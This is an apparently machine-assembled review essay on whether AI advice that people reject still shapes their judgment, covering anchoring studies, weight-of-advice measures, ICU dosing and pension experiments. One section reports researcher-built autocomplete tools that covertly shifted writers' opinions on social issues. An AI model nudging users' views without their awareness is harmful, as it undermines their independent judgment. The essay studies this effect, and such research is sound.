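# Whether rejected AI advice still leaves lasting effects on human judgment

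## What counts as rejecting advice, and how a leftover effect is measured

Many AI systems only make recommendations, such as a drug dose, a bail decision or a sales forecast, which a person with the authority to decide then adopts or rejects. Advice is rejected when the person reads it and does not adopt it. If that person holds the formal power to decide, "overridden" means the same thing. Rejected advice may still affect the final decision, the reasons for it or later decisions. Its residual influence is the difference between these and what they would have been if the person had not read the advice.

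Suppose an intensive-care doctor is treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and plans to give 40 millilitres of fluid an hour. An AI recommends 80. She thinks 80 is too much for this patient's heart, so she rejects the advice and prescribes 46. The hospital logs an override, but the patient still gets 6 millilitres an hour more than she had planned before seeing the recommendation.

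The doctor is invented, but Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested a similar situation in a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient. Thirty-eight doctors each saw six cases. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), read a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and prescribed again. Then they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Yet they moved their own doses toward the recommended dose by a similar share of the original gap, with no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. With only 76 unsafe trials, this is weak evidence that both kinds of advice had an equal effect, and the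 average mixes doctors who would have stopped the dose with the few who would not. Still, counting refusals and measuring changes in dose can evidently lead to quite different conclusions about the same doctors.

### Kinds of rejection

If a doctor changes her prescription from 40 to 46 after an AI recommends 80, the final number alone doesn't show whether she rejected the advice. She may have given the AI some credit and moved toward its number on purpose, in which case she followed the advice in part. Or she may have judged that 80 was wrong, rejected it outright, and drifted upward without meaning to.

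Studies that count anything short of full adoption as rejection group partial movement toward the advice with outright rejection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) object to scoring advice only as followed or not followed. They had 228 critical care physicians choose treatments for difficult sepsis cases from a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A choice could match a plan the AI mentioned, be one step away from it ("adjacent"), or be further away. They call moving toward the advice without accepting it "advice adaptation".

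Rejecting advice is easier to recognise when the options are few and distinct. A judge who detains a defendant after an AI recommended release can't choose a compromise between the two. Any leftover effect has to appear elsewhere, such as in how sure she feels or how she treats the next defendant.

The hardest test of a person's independent judgment is information they have no reason to use, either because someone has told them it is worthless or because the law makes it irrelevant. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review, describes such an experiment with judges. All of them read about a serious injury and estimated the damages they would award. Half had first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who never saw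 the motion, even though the threshold had no bearing on what the injury was worth. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A number or option that people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it, even when they know it is irrelevant.

That result does not apply directly to AI advice. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that an estimate from a reasonably accurate system is information, and that people who move toward it are using that information, as they should. His example is an experiment whose designers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when its real accuracy was far lower, and then described their reliance on it as a bias. The objection is sound for advice that people partly follow. It has some force even for the doctor who rejects the advice, since she could reasonably think both that 80 is wrong and that her own 40 was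 slightly low. It has no force for the $75,000 threshold, which is why experiments with worthless advice are such important evidence in this literature.

A leftover pull isn't necessarily harmful either. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, when the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a plan next to it were far more likely to have picked one of the best treatments than those who chose a plan further away. This may be partly because the good plans in those cases happened to be next to the poor one.

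Asking people whether advice affected them is not a reliable way to measure its effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and many participants were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, is a separate subject because it concerns accepted advice. Successful persuasion is also separate, because someone who comes to agree with an argument has not rejected it. Studies of successful persuasion can show how long a changed belief lasts, but they apply to rejected advice only by analogy.

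### Weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure movement in a judge–advisor experiment, a laboratory task in which a person gives an estimate, sees advice, and gives a final estimate. They then compute a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means no movement toward the advice, and 1 means full adoption. The doctor's weight is (46 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.15, so she moved 15% of the way toward advice she rejected. For comparison, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a mean weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI's help. That mean includes advice they took as well as advice they rejected.

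Other common measures would miss the doctor because she would score zero on them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that record only whether people accepted or rejected the AI's output, and others that use a "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's.

The ratio is least reliable when people reject the advice and its true weight is small. If the AI had said 42, a change of one millilitre would have counted as a weight of 0.5, so researchers often discard cases where the advice is close to the first estimate. Many also change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. A doctor who moves away from the AI's advice, from 40 to 36, has a weight of −0.1, which becomes 0. If half of a group moves 0.1 toward the advice and half moves 0.1 away, the true average is 0, but the average after this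 adjustment is 0.05.

The measured weight of advice also depends on the averaging method. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the same experiment, in which people made forecasts with advice from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. A regression that pooled all the rounds gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. Averaging each participant's ratios, after the usual trimming, gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which moved the enterprise AI from the highest weight to the lowest. The pooled regression gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Comparing weights from different studies therefore means little without knowing how each was calculated.

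Advice can still have an effect when its measured weight is zero. A person may keep her initial estimate but become more confident in it. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat a shift in confidence as a second way of using advice.

### Compared with what

Residual influence is the difference between the judgment a person made after rejecting advice and the one the same person would have made without seeing it. Weight of advice uses the person's first estimate as a stand-in for the judgment without advice, but the two sometimes differ. If the doctor would have looked at the chart again anyway and gone up to 44, the advice accounts for two of the six extra millilitres. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes a related problem with measuring advice-taking when the person and the adviser work from the same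 information. A doctor who looks at the chart again may move toward the AI's number because the AI derived it from the same chart.

The alternative is to compare her with doctors who never saw the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did this with 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For a given patient, some doctors saw the AI's dose and others saw no advice, and none had to commit to a first estimate. Fluid prescriptions made with the AI's dose on screen differed from those made without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. But this figure counts differences in either direction and combines doctors who followed the AI with doctors who ignored it.

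Comparing only the doctors who rejected the advice with doctors who saw none is misleading, because people who reject advice differ from people who accept it. Suppose half of all doctors would give 30 millilitres and the other half 60, so that doctors without an AI average 45. The AI recommends 80. The doctors at 60 accept, while those at 30 refuse and still give 30. The refusers average 15 millilitres less than the unaided group, which makes it look as if the AI pushed them away from its advice, even though they gave the same amount they would have given without it.

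Figures that Sivaraman and colleagues report illustrate how the error can also run the other way. Without advice, 8.0% of choices matched the plan the AI would have recommended and 33.3% were adjacent to it. With a single recommended treatment on screen, the shares were 26.8% and 33.2%. Among choices that did not match the AI's plan, the adjacent share therefore rose from 36% to 45%. That rise could occur even if the advice drew no one who rejected it closer to the AI's plan, because the same numbers would appear if about a fifth of all choices had moved from a distant plan straight to the AI's.

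When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans rose from 25.5% to 38.8% of *all* choices. Outright acceptance alone cannot produce that rise, so it looks more like a real leftover effect, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was good, adjacent plans fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

Any sorting of people by what they did after seeing the advice risks this problem. In one of Festor and colleagues' staged cases, an unsafe recommendation shifted the group's doses overall, but no shift was apparent among doctors who did not ask for senior help. The doctors who asked may have been easier to sway, or the advice may have unsettled them and led them to ask. Sorting can also happen before anyone rejects advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with it. The paper raises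 the concern that its treatment changed people's first answers, and so changed which images they could later reconsider.

Randomly assigning people to see the advice avoids these problems, but only when measuring the effect on the whole group. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that such an experiment identifies the difference in error between human decisions made with and without an AI's recommendation. The group that saw no advice also includes people who would have rejected it, but because they never saw it, researchers can't tell who they are. To isolate the people who reject advice, a researcher also needs either a first estimate from each person or advice so plainly worthless that everyone has reason to reject it.

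### How long the effect lasts

The extra six millilitres are an effect on a single decision. Residual influence could also affect later decisions, such as one about the next patient, for whom the AI gives no advice, or persist for weeks or months, after the hospital has removed the system. These effects differ in duration, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out how to keep the durations apart in a trial. Their definitions all concern outcomes at one moment under different histories:

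- The immediate effect compares having the AI for the first time now with never having had it.
- The habituation effect compares having had it all along with having it for the first time now. Added to the immediate effect, it gives the total effect of constant use.
- The "skilling" effect compares having had it on every decision until now, but not on this one, with never having had it.

None of these is specific to rejected advice, but the skilling effect is the right template for measuring any effect that remains after the AI is gone. Few trials could estimate it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

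They also show that trials which randomise case by case give biased results when the effects of earlier exposure carry over, because the people judging the "no AI" cases have already seen the AI's advice on other cases. The sepsis experiment randomised in this way. Each physician saw advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which served as the unaided baseline. Unless that case came first, advice on earlier cases may already have influenced the baseline judgment.

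Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, offer a more general way to state the comparison. Their "residual human state" is what a person carries forward from a history of dealing with AI, including skill, habits of reliance and acquired biases, relative to what she would have carried forward from a different history. In symbols:

residual effect = Φ(X₀, Γ) − Φ(X₀, Γᶜ)

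Here X₀ is the person at the start, Γ is the course of events with the AI, Γᶜ is the alternative course of events, and Φ is the process that turns a person and a course of events into a later state. The alternative can also include AI; for example, the same system could present its advice differently. No one lives through both courses of events, so experiments can estimate only an average effect over groups.

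The second term matters most for rejected advice because it changes over time. People who never encounter the AI also practise, forget and change their minds, so a person's own earlier state is a poor baseline. An experiment by Corbett and Tangen best illustrates the framework. It involved 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some had a conversation with an AI aimed at correcting the misconception, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the corrected group than in the neutral group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two months later, the gap was 20.8 points.

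The gap in belief between the corrected and neutral groups shrank by 15.8 points, over two-fifths of the correction's initial effect. In a reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, only 6.0 points of this came from belief rebounding in the corrected group. The other 9.8 came from the neutral group, whose members came to believe the misconception less without being corrected. This split assumes that the people who dropped out had no unmeasured differences from those who stayed, and some of the neutral group's decline may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each participant's strongest misconception. The study measured successful persuasion rather than rejected advice, but the arithmetic is the same for both, so an effect may seem to fade partly because the comparison group has moved closer to the treated group.

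### Why advice looks easy to undo

People often think an AI that only advises is easy to undo. Wang and Baiocchi describe the usual arrangement in high-stakes work as one where "the human has the final say". If nothing happens until a person agrees, a refused recommendation seems to have changed nothing, since the dose of 80 never reached the patient and the hospital can switch the system off tomorrow and carry on as before. Some proposals for making highly capable AI safe rely on the similar idea that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, leaves every action to people.

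This reasoning assumes that advice can affect judgment only at the moment of decision. The doctor who prescribed 46 had the final say and used it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that a person can remain formally "in the loop" while her practical ability to contest or supervise the system changes. Switching the AI off would end the recommendations, but to "undo" them fully would also mean recovering the judgments users would have made if they had never read them.

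## Laboratory tests of advice people were told to ignore

The most direct way to test for a leftover effect is to give people advice and tell them it is worthless. They then have no reason to move their judgments toward it, so the correct weight is 0 and any consistent movement toward the advice is residual influence. This also tests free disposal, the assumption that people can freely ignore information. Economists rely on this assumption when they prove that extra information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off, and courts rely on something similar when they ask a judge to disregard inadmissible evidence.

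### Moving toward useless advice

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which adults estimated quantities in the judge–advisor format. The researchers described some of the advice as useless, but participants still moved their estimates toward it.

Participants might have moved toward the useless advice on purpose. A participant could assume that a researcher wouldn't show her a meaningless number, and give it some weight just in case. The researchers therefore controlled for intentional use of the advice, and the shift remained. They also found that the part of the shift they attributed to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. On this view, a shift toward advice has a deliberate part, which grows with the quality of the advice, and an unintended part, which is the same for good and bad advice.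 A doctor who decides that an AI's suggested dose is wrong would remove only the deliberate part, so her own estimate would still shift toward that dose.

The control matters because some of the movement is probably deliberate. In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, Schultze (2010) showed people numbers and told them that the numbers came from a random number generator and had no validity whatsoever. People still did not discount them completely. Schultze attributed this partly to a mistaken belief that the numbers had some validity, and partly to the knowledge that came to mind as people considered them. Experimenters cannot observe intentions directly, so the control may have missed some deliberate use in the later experiments too.

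In four experiments in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but those numbers still shifted their final judgments. The size of the shift was related to people's confidence only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that they did not regard the arbitrary numbers as information. It made no difference whether the number supposedly came from a person or a computer.

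People may also move toward advice out of politeness. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, discusses the idea that people give advice a token weight because an adviser who feels ignored may stop helping. That could explain some movement toward a colleague's suggestion, but not toward a number that people know came from a random number generator.

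Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, measured how much a random price can change what people are willing to pay. They asked students whether they would buy each of six goods, such as a cordless mouse or an art book, at a price the student had drawn at random from between $0 and $99. Students who thought the price too high said no, so the task resembles rejected advice more closely than most anchoring experiments do. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the goods with real money. Each extra dollar in the random price raised the stated amount by 24 cents on average.

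This design avoids two of the measurement problems described earlier. Suppose each answer is a mixture:

stated value = (1 − w) × own value + w × random price

The price is random, so it is unrelated to what the student already thought the goods were worth. The slope of 0.24 therefore estimates the average w, the same quantity as the weight of advice, without requiring a first estimate from anyone. The slope averages over students who said yes and students who said no, so it does not isolate the effect on those who refused.

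### When moving toward advice is sensible

The main objection to calling any of this a bias is the one Collins raises, that advice is usually information. A simple model shows how much weight such information deserves. Suppose a person's estimate and an adviser's estimate each equal the truth plus an error, the errors are independent, and neither runs systematically high or low. The most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

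best weight = variance of own error ÷ (variance of own error + variance of adviser's error)

If both estimates are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, and averaging them halves the error variance. If the adviser's error variance is three times the person's own, the best weight is 0.25.

People usually give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 346 effect sizes from 53 articles and finds that people move 39% of the way toward advice on average. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants missed an average of 13% of the possible gains in accuracy because they trusted their own judgments more than the adviser's, even when nothing about the adviser's accuracy justified it. Someone who moves 30% of the way toward a reasonably good AI's estimate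 is, if anything, giving it too little weight.

Tests that use useless advice avoid the objection because the best weight for that advice is 0. Most AI studies don't avoid it, because they typically look for bias in cases where the AI was wrong, and participants had no way of knowing which cases those were. For example, in the experiment that Collins criticises, participants practised predicting whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that matched its advertised accuracy. In the test that followed, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%, and treated agreement with the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring. To avoid that "bias" completely, participants would have had to ignore the AI on exactly the cases where it was wrong. Collins also points out that in the conditions where people followed fewer wrong predictions,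 they also followed fewer right ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* has a similar difficulty. It measures anchoring by weight of advice, but accepts that a weight of 50% is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. A weight of 30% could therefore come from anchoring, learning or both.

The right weight in the laboratory experiments is 0 because the advice they use is too poor for any hospital to buy. When a doctor rejects a recommended dose for reasons of her own, the right weight for that recommendation might be 0.05.

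### Why a dismissed number can still pull

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and their explanations differ on whether rejecting a number should remove its effect.

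The oldest explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop too early. If so, rejecting the advice should work fairly well. A doctor who already has 40 in mind has no need to start from 80, and one who does start there could correct the error by adjusting further. This explanation does not easily account for people with a first estimate of their own moving toward a number they know to be useless. Direct evidence for it is also poor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) describes four studies with 898 participants that found no sign of the predicted one-way adjustment. Two of the four found no anchoring at all, which is also a problem for other explanations of anchoring.

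A second explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering a number leads people to recall facts that support it. To judge whether 80 is right, the doctor first considers how it could be right, so she recalls facts that fit a high dose, such as the patient's falling blood pressure. She still has those facts in mind when she chooses her own dose. *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* reports three studies that support this account. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, propose a similar explanation, in which an anchor brings to mind the features it shares with the thing people are judging and makes the differences harder to recall.

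If selective accessibility is correct, the doctor who dismisses 80 is still influenced by the facts she recalled while considering it. To counter this, she would also have to recall facts that point the other way. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports two studies in which asking people to consider the opposite reduced anchoring.

In a variant of this account, people recall knowledge that fits their own answer to the comparison rather than the anchor. A doctor who decides "less than 80" would then recall reasons for a lower dose, so her refusal would partly protect her. Two small studies support this variant, finding weaker anchoring among people who placed the true value below a high anchor or above a low one. If the variant is right, an effect measured across everyone who saw a number overstates the effect on those who dismissed it.

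Under the third explanation, scale distortion, reading 80 doesn't change the doctor's view of the patient, but "a moderate amount of fluid" now corresponds to a larger number for her. Disagreeing with the AI about the patient would therefore not help, but waiting would, because the distortion should disappear once she is no longer thinking about the number.

### How well anchoring has replicated

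Anchoring has replicated better than many effects in psychology, though the evidence is weaker for plainly irrelevant numbers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. At that size, the average person who saw a high number gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people who saw a low one. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error, so the average covers experiments with very different outcomes.

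The meta-analysis finds "reduced (or null)" effects for random numbers, for numbers people saw only by chance, and for numbers measuring something other than what people were estimating. Incentives and debiasing attempts were also associated with smaller effects. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people, in which knowledge of the subject and debiasing again made a difference but incentives did not.

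Other work also suggests that the famous early anchoring results were too large. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that incidental numbers do not reliably anchor people. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a classic experiment with a large replication. The replication reported a bigger standardised effect, but the raw shifts in people's estimates were smaller in every case. The two studies may have calculated the standardised effect differently, but the raw shift in the dose is what matters to a patient.

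The weak results for random numbers may understate the effect of rejected AI advice. Unlike a random number, an AI's recommended dose concerns the right patient and is in the right units, and the doctor has to consider it to reject it. But doctors know far more about fluid doses than most people know about the membership of the United Nations, and knowledge reduces anchoring. Only experiments on professionals can show which of these differences matters more.

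In earlier experiments on ordinary advice, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice that was very far from their first estimate, but still adjusted their estimate by a larger amount the farther away the advice was. If the same holds for advice people reject, a wildly wrong recommendation could shift their final estimate more than a slightly wrong one, even though people find it easier to dismiss.

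### How long the pull lasts

The explanations also differ on how long the effect should last. Yoon and Fong note that effects of insufficient adjustment or scale distortion should vanish as the number fades from mind, whereas selective accessibility allows for a lasting effect. Mussweiler (2001), in *The durability of anchoring effects*, used general-knowledge questions and found that anchoring was as strong after a delay as without one. In a similar 2008 experiment, Blankenship and colleagues found a weaker effect after a week, and no lasting effect when a second task had occupied people's attention while they considered the number. Killingsworth and Izbiky, in *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, found no significant change after a three-minute delay, but they had only 176 of the 1,844 participants they calculated they would have needed.

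If thinking about a number makes its effect last, as Blankenship's result suggests, a doctor who carefully considers the AI's suggested dose before rejecting it may be influenced by it for longer than one who barely glances at it.

Yoon and Fong followed people for the longest. Their first study began with 194 students, of whom 150 returned for every session. Each extra dollar in the random price raised students' valuations by 24 cents at the start and by 12 cents after four to eight weeks. Nearly all of the decline came early, and the effect then held steady. Most students could no longer remember the price they had drawn, and the effect was not significantly stronger among those who could.

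A second study, with 628 people online, tested whether the students might only have been trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. Half the participants said yes or no to the random price, then waited a week before putting any value on the goods. The random price's effect at one week was about the same in both halves, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

A third study included a comparison group who never saw a random price. A week later, people who had seen a high price were no longer paying more than this group, while low and middling prices had a more stable effect. There is also no correct answer to how much a person should want a humidifier. A doctor who returns to a patient after a week has new test results, which should weaken the influence of an old number somewhat.

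Advice can have lasting effects that improve judgment. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that people who had received good advice made better first estimates on new problems. Recording only whether advice had changed later judgments would not distinguish this learning from anchoring.

### Retracted information and failed correction

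AI advice often comes with reasons, and these can still influence people after they reject the recommendation. Johnson and Seifert showed something similar in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. Readers first learned that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. They did so less when the story offered another cause for the fire. Walter and Tukachinsky pooled the research in 2020 and found that the influence left after a correction was small on average, but not zero.

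Readers of the warehouse story believed the information before they learned it was false. A doctor who distrusts a recommendation from the start never makes it part of her understanding of the patient in the same way, so the comparison fits best when she accepts the AI's reasoning at first and then changes her mind.

According to Wilson and Brekke's *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), a person can correct for effects like these only if she notices the unwanted influence, wants to remove it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her judgment to make the correction. If she misjudges the size, she may correct too little or too much. The doctor who prescribed 46 after reading 80 can guess that any pull was upward, but she can't know its size.

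*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who use a risk-assessment tool, cites earlier experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected their behaviour. *What have I just done?* reviews evidence that anchoring occurs despite warnings and rewards for accuracy, so telling people about the danger does not reliably help. The reductions in the large meta-analysis show that some interventions work, but a general warning doesn't tell people how much to correct their judgment.

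A hospital could not easily work out that amount for each doctor either. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures do not reliably show how susceptible an individual is to anchoring.

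## Experiments with AI suggestions that users declined

AI suggestions in ordinary use are often plausible, unlike the worthless advice in laboratory tests, and people decline them for many reasons. A declined suggestion might still shift a person's answer, narrow the options she considers, change her confidence, or make her less willing to say "I don't know". Researchers have found each of these effects among people who saw AI suggestions, but they have rarely checked for them among the people who declined the suggestions.

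### Biased autocomplete

In 2026, news outlets reported that AI writing tools change people's opinions even when people ignore the suggestions. They were covering *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote short essays on contested issues, and some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

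In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could insert by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. Afterwards, the autocomplete group's opinions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than the unaided group's.

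Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that autocomplete works partly by leading people to include biased viewpoints in their writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also states that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. If so, people who accept none of the text should be less affected, unless the suggestions also change what they write in their own words.

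In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the biased tool moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's side, and the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Few participants had noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with AI help found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

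These failed warnings are weaker evidence of anchoring than a failed instruction to ignore a random number, because an argument can be sound even if it comes from a biased source. One suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader who finds that convincing has no reason to discard it when she learns that the tool is biased. She might reasonably wonder which arguments the tool left out, but the warning doesn't supply them.

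### People who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of the people who used the tool in the first experiment put none of its words in their essays. Published accounts use two different wordings about whether these people's opinions also shifted. Dolan writes that the shift occurred "even among" them, which would mean that they moved as a group. In the same article, Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which could mean only that the overall average still shifts when they are counted. Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also use "including". None of the three articles gives a separate figure for this group, and neither version of the paper mentions them in its abstract.

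An average shift of 0.45 points, for example, could mean that everyone moved by about that much. It could also mean that the 30% who accepted nothing did not move at all while the other 70% moved by 0.64 points, since 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.45. Without a separate figure for those who accepted nothing, the half-point shift is evidence about biased autocomplete in general and does not show that declined suggestions change opinions.

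A separate figure from the first experiment would also be hard to interpret, because opponents of testing probably declined the suggestions more often than supporters did. The second experiment allows a better test, because researchers can compare each person's change of opinion with the change in the control group.

People can also accept none of the AI's words without rejecting its advice. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool to write about social media, replaying each session as they talked. One had turned down a suggestion, thinking "this suggestion is fine, but I'd rather articulate in my own way". Another typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing. Both kinds of writer could be counted as accepting nothing, but one who restates the AI's argument in her own words may have been persuaded by it, and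 one who types too fast for suggestions to appear has read no advice to reject.

How suggestions are likely to affect people who truly reject them depends on why opinions shifted, which the experiments were not designed to find out. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or might infer their opinions from it. Under either explanation, suggestions could shift a person's opinions only by first altering what she wrote. The biased arguments might also come to mind more easily afterwards, much as in the selective accessibility account of anchoring. That could happen even to someone whose essay used nothing the AI suggested.

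### Shifted answers in a pension experiment

Partial influence is easier to measure when the answer is a set of numbers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Half then saw an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo, half saw a conservative one recommended by GPT-4o, and all chose again. Participants knew that the recommendation came from an AI but not which model. They received a cash bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

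The researchers scored each portfolio by its position on the line between the two recommendations:

position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) ÷ ‖A − C‖²

Here A, C and p are lists of eleven percentages, for the aggressive recommendation, the conservative recommendation and the participant's portfolio. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖A − C‖² is the sum of the squared differences between A and C. The conservative recommendation scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. After adjustment for people's first portfolios, those who saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.37 higher on average than those who saw the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). So the two groups' final portfolios differed, on this scale, by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. The recommendations were assigned at random, like the prices in Yoon and Fong's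 experiment, so the difference is an effect of the advice.

The advice changed how much risk people took. The aggressive recommendation allocated 40 percentage points more to high-risk products than the conservative one, and people who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than people who saw the conservative one. The two groups' returns relative to risk did not detectably differ. Half the participants also read a short rationale for the recommendation, but this had no detectable effect on how much of it they adopted.

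The 37% is an average across people who adopted the recommendation, moved part of the way or ignored it, so the individual choices are more informative about refusal. Of the 400 participants, 323 revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation. Their average weight of advice was 0.51. The other 77, the clearest refusals in the experiment, kept their first portfolios unchanged.

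Those 77 participants show that people can sometimes set advice aside, but they had an advantage that many decision-makers lack. They had already committed to a portfolio, and the screen displayed it beside the AI's, so they could copy it. Someone who sees the AI's portfolio before working out her own has no earlier choice of her own to copy. The experiment also ended once they had chosen, so nobody could observe whether the advice affected their next investment decision.

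Another group comes closer to showing residual influence. After making their final choices, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% actually had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken had little reason to follow the AI, yet they moved about 14% of the way to its recommendation, compared with 26% among everyone else.

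That 14% is suggestive at best. Choi and colleagues asked about the belief only after the final choice, so some people may have adopted it to justify a choice they had already made. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and a second look at the product table might have moved some portfolios in the same direction. A second look is unlikely to be the main explanation for the sample as a whole, because changes in people's holdings tracked the recommendation they saw and not the one they didn't see. But this comparison doesn't separate out the people who thought their own portfolio was better.

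### A narrower or different set of options

Advice can affect a person's reasons without changing her conclusion. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed disagreed with the AI and wrote against it. One said a suggestion "made me want to push back at it". The resulting passage expressed the writer's own view, but on a topic the AI had chosen. Another interviewee said the AI had not influenced them, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". That reasoning fails for writers who rebut the suggestions they reject, because a rebuttal takes up space they might have used for an argument of their own.

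To look for the same pattern on a larger scale, the researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some people wrote alone, others with an AI that favoured social media, and others with one that criticised it. The researchers used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. Writers with the critical AI devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable AI wrote more about global connections. Essays written without AI covered a broader range of topics than those written with either AI.

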